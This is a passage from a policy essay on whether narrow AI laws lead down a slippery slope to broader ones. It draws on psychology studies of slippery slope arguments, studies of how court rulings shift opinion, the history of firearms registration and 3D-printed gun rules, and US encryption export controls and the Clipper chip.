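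A law against fake nudes might make it easier to punish other faked images of real people, and a list of dangerous models might well get longer. But publishing a model's weights doesn't much resemble making a fake nude, so the experiments give little reason to expect similarity to turn a content rule into an open-weight ban. A legislator who thinks of both as "dangerous AI" could still connect them, and no participant in these experiments had to choose between competing ideas of what counts as similar.

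The 2006 paper also includes an experiment showing that people don't treat all slippery slope arguments as fallacies. Sixty students each read four arguments, about identity cards, voluntary euthanasia, newspaper deliveries to a small shop, and postal deliveries to houses with vicious dogs. They found an argument more convincing when the story made the feared outcome likely, and when that outcome was worse. This roughly matches decision theory, in which a small chance of something terrible can be a good reason not to act.

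### What people hear when someone warns of a slope

Haigh, Wood and Stewart (2016), in *Slippery Slope Arguments imply opposition to change*, wrote 24 slippery slope arguments and studied how readers interpreted them. In the first of four studies, 23 people read the arguments and wrote down what they inferred about the speaker. On average, they concluded that the speaker opposed the first step for 77 per cent of the arguments, and they almost never concluded that the speaker supported it.

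Next, 45 students estimated how likely each feared outcome was, and how likely it would be if the first step went ahead. The averages were 18 and 25 per cent, so the students thought the first step made the outcome more likely but still expected it not to happen.

The seven-point difference is only a rough measure of how slippery the students thought the slopes were. The 18 per cent estimate includes cases where the first step happens, so the gap between taking the step and not taking it should be wider than seven points. But a country that legalises cannabis probably already has relaxed views on drugs, so it would be more likely to legalise cocaine even if the first law had no effect on the second. The students also answered both questions on the same screen, which may have encouraged them to give different numbers.

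The other two studies looked at speakers who seemed to contradict themselves. Haigh and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 24 students as they read short stories in which a character made a slippery slope argument. Readers took about 2.2 seconds to get past the feared outcome when the character had already supported the first step, compared with about 1.9 seconds when the character opposed it or had no stated view. Another 45 students found the arguments less persuasive when they came from a supporter of the first step. The arguments weren't very persuasive from any speaker, though, and the average rating was at the midpoint of the scale even when the speaker opposed the step.

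This makes it harder to argue for a narrow AI rule that includes a guarantee for open models. Advocates have to warn about the slippery slope to explain why the guarantee matters, and listeners will tend to take the warning as opposition to the rule.

Conservatives consistently rated slippery slope arguments as more logical than liberals did in *And the Next Thing You Know* (Anderson et al., 2025), which reports 15 studies with samples from the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and Chile. The studies mostly used everyday arguments with no political content, such as the claim that eating one cookie tonight will lead to eating ten tomorrow and soon to regaining 15 pounds. The researchers attribute the difference to conservatives' greater reliance on intuition. People at the political extremes did not differ reliably from moderates.

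The link was modest. In the first four studies, which had between 200 and 276 participants each, ideology accounted for between 3 and 10 per cent of the variation in ratings. According to PsyPost's *Conservatives are more prone to slippery slope thinking*, the team also had ChatGPT classify more than 57,000 comments from political forums on Reddit, and found more slippery slope reasoning in the conservative ones. Comments that used it tended to get more upvotes.

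A general readiness to believe in slippery slopes seems to be a fairly stable trait. Adelman, Verkuyten and colleagues, in *On a slippery slope to intolerance*, built a questionnaire to measure it, using six samples totaling 5,974 people. Anderson et al. report that people who score high on it tend to trust others less and to be more drawn to conspiracy theories. Someone prone to this kind of thinking may still be right about AI law, but the popularity of a slippery slope argument is poor evidence for it.

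### Do laws change minds?

Volokh's attitude-altering slopes depend on people taking a law as a sign of what is right. In 2015, Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck used the US Supreme Court's upcoming ruling on same-sex marriage to test this, and they report the results in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017).

Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017) describes an experiment with 1,673 people, run before the Supreme Court ruled on gay marriage. Some participants read a made-up expert opinion that the Court would very probably rule in favour, and others read that it very probably would not. Those who expected a favourable ruling thought that more Americans supported gay marriage, and they became more supportive themselves.

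The real ruling had a narrower effect. Tankard and Paluck surveyed the same 1,063 people five times between March and late July. After the ruling, people thought other Americans were more supportive, but their own opinions did not change. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, members of the research team put the shift in perceived support at twice the rise in personal support over the previous 15 years.

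Even this effect can reverse when the ruling is unpopular. *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights* (Clark, Paluck and colleagues, 2023) examines the 2022 *Dobbs* decision, which ended the constitutional right to abortion. It uses 5,489 interviews with one group surveyed repeatedly and 10,107 interviews from separate samples. After the ruling, the support for legal abortion that people perceived among Americans rose by 2.4 percentage points in the first group and 2.0 in the separate samples. People's own views on whether abortion should be legal barely changed, and any shift was against the ruling.

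The likely reason is that people judge what others think from the public reaction as well as from the ruling, and they saw rainbow flags and weddings in 2015 but protests in 2022. If a modest AI law passed amid loud complaints from developers and users of open models, people might conclude that the public opposed such laws, which would make the next one harder to pass.

People did follow the Court in two respects, though. After a draft of the decision leaked, support for overturning the earlier abortion ruling rose by 3.0 points in the repeated survey and 6.4 points in the separate samples, mostly among Republicans. People's average estimate of the age at which a fetus can survive outside the womb also fell, from above 15 weeks before the ruling to below 15 weeks after it. The law in the case banned most abortions after 15 weeks, so people may have taken the legal limit as a medical fact.

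A compute threshold could work on people the same way. They might come to see a number that legislators chose for convenience as the point at which AI becomes dangerous. That belief could make the threshold harder to lower, because an agency would have to explain why smaller models had become a threat. It could also help anyone who wanted to ban all models above the threshold.

Studies over longer periods find that laws do shift personal attitudes. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* reports that anti-gay bias fell faster in states that had passed their own same-sex marriage laws. A later summary in *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* says that bias was already falling but fell much faster after legalisation. In Europe, Aksoy, Carpenter and colleagues found that attitudes to sexual minorities improved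 only after countries gave same-sex couples legal recognition.

These findings may not conflict with the Court studies. Tankard and Paluck stopped surveying people four weeks after the ruling, and a law may take years to change what people think. A state that passes its own law also differs from one where judges impose it. Residents of a state that passes its own law may have been changing their minds faster for other reasons, and researchers can't assign laws to states at random.

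Even if laws do change attitudes over time, a slippery slope also requires that voters who get used to one rule become friendlier to a different rule. Aksoy and colleagues looked for a similar effect and found that views on other social issues did not change when countries recognised same-sex couples. If AI laws work the same way, a law against fake nudes should make people more willing to punish fake nudes but do little to their views on model weights. But voters may treat everything with "AI" in its name as one issue, since most know much less about model weights than about marriage.

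### Counting the voters who would switch

None of these studies tests the enforcement need slope, which depends on how the no-rule voters rank the other two options, not on anyone changing their mind. Corner and colleagues (2006) suggest that some British voters might have similar preferences, ranking no identity cards first, compulsory cards second, and a costly, half-compulsory compromise last. They left the idea for future work.

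Opinion polls can't find these people if they ask about each policy separately, for example whether respondents support safety testing, then licensing, then a ban on open or very advanced models. Somebody who wants no rule will say no every time, whichever rule they would choose if they had to have one. To show how much such polls miss, the results below compare the invented electorate from the previous section with a second one, identical except that its no-rule voters prefer the light rule to the strict one.

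| No-rule voters' second choice | Light rule against no rule | Strict rule against no rule | Strict rule against light rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 65–35 | 35–65 | 70–30 |
| Light rule | 65–35 | 35–65 | 35–65 |

A poll that asked about the two rules separately would measure only the first two columns, which are the same for both electorates, so it could not show that the slope exists in only one electorate.

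Such a poll can still show the maximum share of voters who would switch. Switchers must come from those who oppose the light rule, so if 80 per cent of voters support safety testing over doing nothing, at most 20 per cent can be switchers. For a strict rule to beat the light one, more than 30 per cent of voters would then have to support testing but prefer the strict rule. The more popular the light rule is, the more a slide to the strict rule depends on people who wanted the strict rule all along.

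Pollsters could count the switchers by asking one extra question. They would describe three policies: no new law, a law requiring safety tests for the most capable models, and a law that also forbids publishing their weights. Respondents would say which they liked best and least, which is enough to rank all three. The description would have to mention that some people get around the testing law by downloading untested models, because respondents who assume the law works have no reason to dislike it. Telling only half the sample about the evasion would show how many people it sways.

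It would also help to ask the respondents who prefer no rule whether they use open models. If those who do rank the strict law last, and those who don't are mostly indifferent, few people could drive the slippery slope. If many non-users strongly dislike having a law that others ignore, the case against narrow rules is much stronger than its supporters have been able to show so far.

Repeating the survey after a real law had passed and people had visibly evaded it would separate two of Volokh's mechanisms. Finding that respondents had always ranked the strict rule above the leaky one would be evidence of an enforcement need slope, whereas respondents who moved the strict rule up their ranking would have changed their attitudes.

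Even a good poll would only describe the public's views. Legislators decide which options come to a vote, they hear more from companies than from survey respondents, and some of them care about issues that most voters ignore. They can leave loopholes in a law for decades while a majority wants them closed, or pass a strict law that few people asked for. Courts can also go against majority opinion, as the Supreme Court did in *Dobbs*.

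## Firearms laws: what followed registration and partial bans

Legislators have written, widened and repealed gun laws for more than a century, so there is a long record of what majorities actually did after a modest first law. The best-known slippery slope argument about guns concerns registration. Volokh treats it as a cost-lowering slope because a list of owners makes later confiscation cheaper.

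Volokh also writes in The Volokh Conspiracy that registration might make later controls less likely. It might provoke gun-rights groups into fighting them harder, or prove so useless that some supporters of gun control change their minds.

Most of the evidence that gun-rights writers cite shows only that registers help the police carry out bans that legislators passed for other reasons, although these writers usually want to show that registers cause bans.

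### Britain, 1903 to 1997

In 1900 anyone in Britain, including a child or a convicted criminal, could buy any kind of gun. By the end of 1997 almost nobody could own a handgun. Olson and Kopel (1999), two American legal writers who favour gun rights, trace this change in *All the Way Down the Slippery Slope*.

Parliament began with the Pistols Act of 1903, which required most pistol buyers to get a licence at the post office. The Act was easy to evade because it covered only guns with barrels of nine inches or less, and pistols with slightly longer barrels soon became popular. There is little sign that this evasion set off an enforcement need slope, in which the difficulty of enforcing a narrow law leads to a broader one. In 1911, soon after burglars shot three London policemen, Parliament still rejected a bill to stop foreigners carrying guns without police permission.

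Britain introduced licensing of rifles and pistols as a temporary measure during the First World War, and in 1920 Parliament made it permanent. The cabinet feared a revolution, although the Home Secretary told Parliament that the bill was meant to keep revolvers from criminals. From then on, anyone who wanted a rifle or pistol had to show the police a "good reason".

Officials then tightened the rule without asking Parliament, which is the danger Schauer saw in vague language. Self-defence counted as a good reason at first, but in 1946 the Home Secretary announced that it no longer did. The police began adding storage conditions to certificates in the 1930s, and in the 1970s they started inspecting applicants' homes.

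The essay's best evidence is a comparison of two kinds of licence. From 1967 Britons needed a certificate to buy a shotgun, but the police had to grant it unless they found something wrong with the applicant. For years they approved about 98 per cent of applications, and legal shotgun ownership kept growing. For rifles and pistols, where the police judged the applicant's reasons, the number of certificate holders fell from 256,000 in 1968 to 173,000 in 1994. In 1988 Parliament let the police refuse a shotgun certificate for lack of a good reason, and within two rounds of renewals the number of legal shotgun owners had dropped by a quarter.

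The 1988 ban on some rifles must explain part of the fall in certificates. But both systems operated in the same country at the same time, and ownership shrank under the one that gave officials discretion. This suggests that people worried about an AI licensing law should look most closely at the grounds on which officials can refuse a license.

Britain's bans followed two massacres. In 1987 Michael Ryan, a licensed gun owner, killed 16 people in Hungerford, and Parliament banned self-loading and pump-action rifles the next year. In 1996 another licensed owner, Thomas Hamilton, killed 16 children and a teacher at a school in Dunblane. The official inquiry recommended tighter licensing but not a ban on all handguns. John Major's government, which was trailing in the polls, banned those above .22 calibre anyway. Tony Blair won the 1997 election and banned the rest. About 57,000 owners had to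 hand in their pistols for compensation. The police had a record of every legal pistol, so hiding one was risky.

Without Dunblane, Britain would probably not have banned handguns in 1997, and a different election result might have kept .22 handguns legal. The earlier laws still mattered. Douglas Hurd, the Home Secretary in 1988, said that the government had prepared most of that year's provisions long before Hungerford and was waiting for the right moment. Many of the ideas came from a 1973 government paper that shooting groups had defeated. By the 1990s only about 4 per cent of households legally owned a gun, so few voters would lose anything from a ban. Licensing probably helped keep ownership low, but Olson and Kopel don't say how many people owned guns before 1920, so they can't show how much it contributed.

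There are other reasons for caution. Olson and Kopel chose Britain because it went all the way down the slippery slope, and they barely discuss countries that licensed guns and stopped there. They also point out that no constitutional court can strike down the laws of a British government with a majority in Parliament, which makes almost any slippery slope argument more plausible there than in the United States. And both killers had licences for their guns, so the public was reacting to a rule that had let dangerous people through, not to people evading it. A supporter of the ban could reasonably call this learning from experience. In AI policy, the equivalent would be a model that passed its official safety test and then helped someone commit an atrocity.

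### New York City's register

New York City began registering rifles and shotguns in 1967. The city already had strict rules on handguns, and the new law required a permit for every long gun and a record of its make, model and serial number. In 1991 the city banned certain semi-automatic rifles and shotguns. *Firearms Registration* (2000), published by the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, reports that the police then wrote to the 2,340 people licensed to own semi-automatic long guns and told them to surrender any banned gun, disable it or take it out of the city. It also reports that owners sent 2,615 of 3,360 guns, or 78 per cent, out of the city.

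The register made the letters possible, but judging by these figures, enforcement was milder than Olson and Kopel suggest when they say the city used it to "confiscate" rifles. Owners could keep their guns elsewhere, and the police said they were taking people at their word for the time being, with spot checks planned. The one raid in the NRA's account was on a Staten Island man who had publicly said he would not comply, so the police had little need of the register to find him.

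The register also doesn't explain why the city passed the ban. California had banned similar rifles in 1989 and New Jersey in 1990, and Congress followed in 1994, all without a general register of rifles. Some people had wanted much stricter limits from the beginning. In 1967, Vincent Broderick, a former police commissioner, told a council committee that nobody in the city should have a right to own a gun of any kind. The Richmond Boro Gun Club and other owners sued over the 1991 ban and lost, both in federal trial court and on appeal.

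A later episode better supports the registration argument. In 2010 New York City set a limit of five rounds for rifles and shotguns, and in 2013 the police told owners of guns that held more to surrender, alter or remove them from the city, according to Reason's *NYPD to Registered Long Gun Owners* (2013). NRA-ILA's *How government officials doom gun registration laws* (2013) reports that hundreds of people received letters and that the guns included target rifles and cowboy guns. The city used details that owners had provided under one law to enforce another that did not exist when many of them registered.

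### Where Congress stopped

The National Firearms Act of 1934 taxed and registered machine guns and short-barrelled shotguns and rifles. The original bill also covered pistols, but Congress removed them. In 1968 President Lyndon Johnson asked for national registration of all guns and licensing of all owners, but Congress instead passed a law requiring gun dealers to keep records of their sales. In 1986 Congress barred the federal government from turning those records into a general register. Gun-rights groups still worry about the hundreds of millions of records that ATF, the federal firearms bureau, has collected from dealers that closed.

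The 1986 law also extended the 1934 one by limiting civilian ownership of machine guns to those lawfully registered before May 1986. The government did not collect those guns, and their owners can still sell them. Washington, D.C., had done much the same with handguns in 1976 by refusing to register new ones. A register can therefore become a ban without confiscation if officials stop accepting new entries. An AI law might well develop the same way, because a government can refuse to approve new models much more easily than it can collect old ones.

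Congress passed its own ban on certain semi-automatic rifles and large magazines in 1994. Olson and Kopel noted that the law defined the banned guns completely and gave ATF no power to add others. People could keep the guns they had, and manufacturers sold similar rifles without the listed features. On an enforcement need slope, these gaps should have led to a stricter law. But the ban was due to expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it, so ending it required no repeal vote, and a Republican Congress let it lapse in 2004.

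Olson and Kopel also expected the background checks that Congress adopted in 1993, which covered only sales by licensed dealers, to grow steadily stricter. But in 2013, even after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, the Senate rejected a proposal to extend the checks to many private sales. The proposal got 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed, and a new ban on semi-automatic rifles got 40.

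In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled in *District of Columbia v. Heller* that the Second Amendment protects an individual's right to keep a handgun at home. Dennis Henigan, a gun-control advocate, thought this would make new controls easier to pass by ending the fear of confiscation, as Volokh's theory of legal barriers predicts. Kopel replied in Cato Unbound (2008) that owners had little reason to relax, because the vote was 5 to 4 and a later Court could shrink the right to almost nothing. The Court later expanded the right instead, striking down New York's restrictions on carrying handguns in June 2022. Two days after that ruling, President Biden signed the most significant federal gun law in almost three decades, which 15 Republican senators had voted for. This fits Henigan's prediction, although a school massacre in Uvalde, Texas, the month before probably mattered more. The limits of the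 right are still uncertain. According to NRA-ILA, the Court was about to hear a challenge in late 2026 to a ban on semi-automatic rifles in Cook County, Illinois.

### Canada and New Zealand

Canada, like New York City, required owners to register ordinary rifles and shotguns, but later repealed the requirement. The register, created under a 1995 law, cost far more than the government had promised, and rural owners hated it. The Conservatives campaigned against it, won a majority in 2011, abolished the long-gun register in 2012 and had more than five million records destroyed. Quebec later set up its own register.

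The bans came even after the register, which opponents had feared most, was gone. In May 2020, less than two weeks after a gunman killed 22 people in Nova Scotia, the Liberal government banned about 1,500 models of gun by cabinet order. It added hundreds more in 2024 and 2025. The cabinet still had the power under the 1995 law to ban guns without asking Parliament. Olson and Kopel had warned in 1999 that this power was the most important part of the law.

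Losing the register did make the ban harder to carry out. Estimates of how many newly banned guns Canadians owned ranged from about 150,000 to more than 500,000. New Zealand had a similar problem because it had stopped registering ordinary long guns in 1983 and licensed owners instead. After a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, Parliament banned most semi-automatic guns within a month. Owners handed in more than 56,000, but nobody knew what share of the total that was. The ban helped lead to a new register, which the country began in 2023.

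### Separating the law from the massacre

*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) compares US states that had suffered a mass shooting with those that had not, over about 25 years. A mass shooting led to roughly 15 per cent more gun bills in the state over the following year. The number of new laws that loosened gun rules rose by about 75 per cent when Republicans controlled the legislature, while there was no significant change in enacted laws when Democrats did.

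Shocks don't reliably tighten the law, and on average their only measurable effect on enacted laws was to loosen them. Some states have still tightened theirs. New York did so within weeks of Sandy Hook, and a Republican legislature in Florida raised the minimum age for buying a rifle after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland. Averages can hide such cases, and the study covers American states, where gun owners are numerous and well organized, while British gun owners were neither.

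The table applies the five questions for judging a slope argument to the older cases.

| Question | Britain | New York City | US Congress | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a visible enforcement gap? | Small: criminals rarely used licensed guns | No: police knew of no violent crime with a registered "assault weapon" | Large: private sales, redesigned rifles | Some: many owners never registered |
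| Would a broader rule close it? | Hardly | Hardly | Partly | Partly |
| Did a pivotal group prefer a broader rule to a leaky one? | No evidence | No evidence | Not enough senators | No evidence |
| Was there a barrier or organized opposition? | Shooting groups, which won in 1973 and lost in 1988 | Few owners, and courts upheld the ban | Strong lobby, 1986 law and, since 2008, the Second Amendment | Strong lobby, no constitutional right |
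| Was extension easier than repeal? | Yes: officials could reinterpret "good reason" | Yes: one council vote | No: the 1994 ban expired by itself | Yes: the cabinet could add models |

The enforcement gap was widest in the United States, where Congress did the least, and small in Britain and New York City, where the rules grew most. These older cases therefore give little support to the enforcement need slope, in which trouble enforcing a narrow law leads to broader ones. They better support concerns about official discretion and about gun owners being too few to resist new restrictions, especially when a massacre puts gun control on the agenda.

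### Guns that people make at home

Home-made guns are a much closer parallel to open AI models, because the maker needs only a design file or a kit and some general-purpose equipment. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) reports that police sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns recovered in crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. These totals don't separate 3D-printed guns from others. Police struggle to trace these "ghost guns" because they have no serial numbers, and a buyer of parts could avoid a background check.

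ATF responded in 2022 with a rule that treated some kits and unfinished frames as firearms. It required their sellers to get a licence, put serial numbers on the parts and check buyers' backgrounds. The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that the 1968 law already covered weapons that a buyer could readily convert to fire, and discussed a kit that someone had turned into a working pistol in about 20 minutes. The majority left harder cases for later, such as parts that need far more work. ATF had extended an old law to a new product without a vote in Congress, but the rule applied to sellers of gun parts and didn't cover people who print frames at home for personal use.

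Governments have also tried to stop people sharing files for printing guns. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to take down its plans for a printable pistol because posting them online counted as an export. By then people had downloaded them about 100,000 times. The group sued, arguing that computer files are protected speech. The government settled in 2018, several states went to court to block the settlement, and copies of the plans stayed online throughout.

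States have since written their own rules. California law already prohibited unlicensed people from printing guns, and the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1089* (2023) added civil liability for distributing gun-making code. In 2025 the state made it an offence to help someone else make a gun illegally, according to a California Department of Justice bulletin (2025). Opponents of content rules fear this progression, in which the law restricts first the person who makes the forbidden thing, then the person who shares the means, and then the machine.

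### Printers that refuse to print

In 2026, lawmakers in three states considered requiring 3D printers to check each design against known gun parts and refuse any that matched. The California bill, AB 2047, followed from an enforcement gap more directly than any of the older laws did. The California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026) explains that printing a gun without a licence was already a crime, but there were "no true barriers" to doing it.

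Early drafts of California's AB 2047, a bill on 3D printers, would have had the state certify detection software and publish a list of approved printers. They would also have made it a crime to disable the software's blocking function in order to make guns (CalMatters, *AB 2047*, 2026). Printer users objected, and dozens of people testified against the bill at one committee meeting. The legislature then removed all three provisions, but Fabbaloo's trade report *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* found that the amended bill also covered industrial machines.

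The governor signed AB 2047 on 26 September 2026. The final text (GovBuddy, *AB 2047*, 2026) requires nothing of manufacturers yet. From July 2027 the state's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM International, a private standards body, has published a standard showing that blocking is feasible. If it has, the department gets two years to write its rules, and a year after that nobody may sell a printer without blocking technology. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department may stop checking.

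New York acted first and kept more of its proposal. It passed its requirement that 3D printers include technology to block gun printing as part of the state budget, so legislators could not reject it without rejecting a large package. LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026) records the budget as signed on 27 May. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) also covers machines that cut a shape out of a block of material. A working group has a year from its first meeting to recommend standards, and the requirement can't begin before 2029. If the group decides that blocking isn't feasible, the requirement is delayed until the group decides that it is. The state may also build a library of gun files and share it with manufacturers, software vendors and experts.

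Washington State restricted homemade guns but left 3D printers, a general-purpose tool, unregulated. In March 2026 its governor signed a law against making untraceable guns at home, which the gun-control group Everytown (2026) had supported. NRA-ILA (2026), which opposed the law, reads it as also restricting possession of gun files. A separate bill to require blocking technology in printers stalled, according to Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls*.

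It is far from clear that a rule on printers would close the gap. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, supports the New York and California measures but told the Associated Press that "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. A manager at Physna, which develops shape-matching software, said shape matching is ready. EFF, a digital rights group, notes that people can build a printer from widely available equipment. Stricter matching would also catch harmless objects. Fortune (2026) gives the example of an S-shaped wall hanger that looks like a part for turning a pistol into a machine gun.

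Two states have extended a rule about guns to 3D printers, a general tool, in law, but no printer has to refuse a job yet. The growing number of untraceable guns is the better explanation for the change. No massacre explains it, although police think a printed gun probably killed the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in New York in 2024. This makes the change the strongest firearms example of a rule being broadened because of a gap in enforcement. It is harder to say whether a pivotal group of voters switched sides. AB 2047 cleared its last Assembly vote by 60 to 18, but its supporters may just have favoured every earlier restriction.

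Organized users made a difference in California. There are now more than three million 3D printers worldwide, up from about 30,000 in 2012, and most of their owners have no interest in guns. They had little reason to object until the rules extended from gun makers to their own machines. In New York, though, the working group can restart the process without another legislative vote if it changes its mind about feasibility.

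## Encryption: what followed export limits and copy protection law

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys an eavesdropper has to try. Under key escrow, later renamed key recovery, a third party holds a spare copy of the key and gives it to the police when they have legal authority to get it.

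For decades the United States limited exports of strong encryption but did not restrict its use within the country. The rule was narrow and covered software that anyone could copy, so it is a closer match for rules about AI models than most gun laws are. In 1997 a House of Representatives committee voted to go much further and ban the domestic sale of encryption the police couldn't get into. By 2000 the government had instead dropped most of the export limits.

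### How an export limit shaped the home market

The US government classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a separate licence for each foreign sale. Approval could take months, and the company had to name the final customer, which a firm that sold through resellers often couldn't do. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) explains why this also affected Americans. A typical US computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making separate versions for export and for home was expensive, particularly when the two had to work together, and a stronger home version made it clear to foreign customers that theirs was weaker. Many companies therefore sold weak encryption to everybody.

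In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed to faster export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could crack such a key in about a month. By January 1997 someone had cracked one in three and a half hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. A 56-bit key is 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, times harder to crack, but in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) showed that equipment costing less than $250,000 could crack one.

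Software continued to support weak encryption after the export rule ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old "export" settings, and that attackers could trick some browsers into using them.

So a narrow rule had a broad effect although no legislature had widened it. A law on AI models in one large market might do the same if developers found it too expensive to make a separate version for everyone else. But developers may prefer to withhold a model from that market, which is easier than building two versions.

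### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would scramble calls on an ordinary telephone. The government feared that criminals would use it, and the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which it announced in April 1993. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that AT&T then withdrew its original product and put Clipper into a new one, which the government agreed to buy in large numbers.

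Every Clipper chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies each held half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block of data containing its 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit key for that call encrypted with the permanent key, and a 16-bit checksum that the receiving chip used to test whether the block was genuine. Police who tapped the call could look up the serial number, collect both halves of the permanent key and decrypt the conversation. To stop people from leaving the block out, the receiving chip would not work until it got a valid one.

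The NSA gave Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, a sample card built on the same design. He found that the receiving chip relied on the checksum alone. Because a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, a user could try made-up blocks until one passed, which would take about that many attempts. The receiving chip would then accept the call, and the police would recover nothing. The New York Times (1994) reported that this could leave Clipper no more useful to the government than encryption already on the market.

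The same article reported that industry executives worried that once Clipper became a federal standard, the government would go on to prescribe it for private companies or require it in exported equipment. In its reply to Blaze, published by the federal standards agency NIST (1994), the government said the technology was available to the private sector on a "strictly voluntary basis". Use was in fact voluntary, and this was the scheme's main weakness, because criminals had no reason to choose a telephone that the police could listen to. Few people bought Clipper devices, and AT&T was the only company to bring out a full product.

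### The vote for a domestic ban

The government then used the export rules to try to persuade companies to develop key recovery. From the end of 1996, companies that promised to do so could export 56-bit products for two years, and private firms could hold the spare keys.

In May 1997, eleven cryptographers and security researchers, including Blaze and Diffie, examined key recovery schemes in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997). They objected that a spare key is a second way into every message, outside the user's control. Employees of the firm that holds it can abuse it, and a large store of keys attracts thieves. The schemes also prevent users from destroying each key after use, a precaution that stops anyone from reading old messages later. Nobody had ever run such a system for millions of users and thousands of police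 forces. In a new edition a year later, the researchers wrote that their finding was still "substantively unchallenged".

Congress was meanwhile considering the SAFE Act, a bill that would have confirmed Americans' right to use and sell any encryption and relaxed the export rules. On 11 September 1997 the House Intelligence Committee replaced its text by voice vote. The committee's *Security and Freedom Through Encryption ("SAFE") Act of 1997* (1997) would have banned selling, importing, or making for distribution, after 31 January 2000, any encryption product that did not let authorized officials read messages immediately. Violators could have gone to prison for up to five years. People could have kept using products they already had.

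The committee argued that encryption had left a gap in law enforcement. It cited the cases of a terrorist who plotted to blow up 11 airliners and kept encrypted files on a laptop, and a drug trafficker who had defeated a court-approved wiretap. Supporters of the original bill had called this a narrow problem that affected about 1,100 wiretaps a year. The committee answered that those wiretaps were the ones that mattered, since they caught the most dangerous criminals. It also cited a 1994 wiretap law as precedent for requiring companies to build in access. This fits the slippery slope that Rizzo and Whitman described, in which the reasons for one law are used to justify another.

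Two weeks later the House Commerce Committee considered an amendment to the same effect from Michael Oxley and Thomas Manton. A former general counsel of the NSA wrote to the chairman opposing it, and another opponent used the letter in the debate (Mondaq's *letter to commerce committee on oxleymanton* (1997)). Campaign groups that often disagreed with one another signed an open letter urging members to reject any domestic limit on encryption. The committee rejected the amendment 35 to 16, according to a Reuters story copied to a mailing list for network engineers (Mauch, *OFFTOPIC*, 1997).

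In its report to the U.S. Congress, the committee accepted that encryption was thwarting the police, but it thought the export rules did little about this while putting American companies at a disadvantage. It voted 44 to 6 for a version of the bill that relaxed the rules and set up a national centre to help the police decrypt messages. Another committee that looked at the same enforcement gap in the same month wanted a much broader restriction. Neither version became law.

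The executives quoted in 1994 were right about what some officials would ask for, but Congress did not agree to it. The request is also hard to blame on the export rule, because the FBI and the NSA wanted access to encrypted messages and would probably have asked for a domestic law even if exports had never been restricted. Diffie and Landau find it hard to judge whether Clipper set off the later confrontations or both came from the same changes in technology and markets.

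### Why the export rules gave way

Diffie and Landau give most weight to the internet. Online shops and banks needed encryption, and the internet made it very hard to keep software inside a country. Companies that once had few foreign customers for security products now risked losing a large market, so they lobbied for change.

Foreign companies were ready to take that market. A 1997 survey by the security company Trusted Information Systems found 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries, and a George Washington University study in June 1999 found more than 800 from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Officials replied that few people used foreign products. The House Intelligence Committee pointed out that American manufacturers still had at least 75 per cent of the world market. Both sides may have been right, since many foreign products could be available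 before many customers switched to them.

Published code also weakened the export rules. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting email, with keys much longer than the rules allowed. Copies soon appeared abroad. A federal grand jury investigated him, but prosecutors brought no charges. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily, and the government did not try to stop publication. Export licensing was designed for finished products made by identifiable companies, but volunteers in many countries could work on open-source software together, and foreign programmers could add any encryption that Americans left out.

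Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program online without applying for a licence. He sued, arguing that source code is speech and that the government can't require permission before people speak. He won in a federal trial court in 1996 and before a panel of the federal appeals court in 1999. The panel objected to a licensing system that gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and offered applicants no court review. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion for a rehearing by a larger group of its judges, but the government changed its rules first and got the case sent back to the trial court. The Supreme Court never ruled on the question. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001), courts in California and Ohio had held that encryption source code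 is protected speech.

The SAFE bill came back in 1999. It went through five House committees, two of which again approved much more restrictive versions. Before it reached the full House, Vice President Al Gore announced on 16 September that the administration would change the rules itself. Gore was running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley. Under the new rules, which took effect on 14 January 2000, most consumer products needed only a single review, whatever their key length, and people who posted open-source encryption online only had to notify the government. The European Union freed exports to its main trading partners that June, and the Clinton administration followed within weeks. By acting before Congress did, the administration avoided a statute that would have taken away its power to tighten the rules later.

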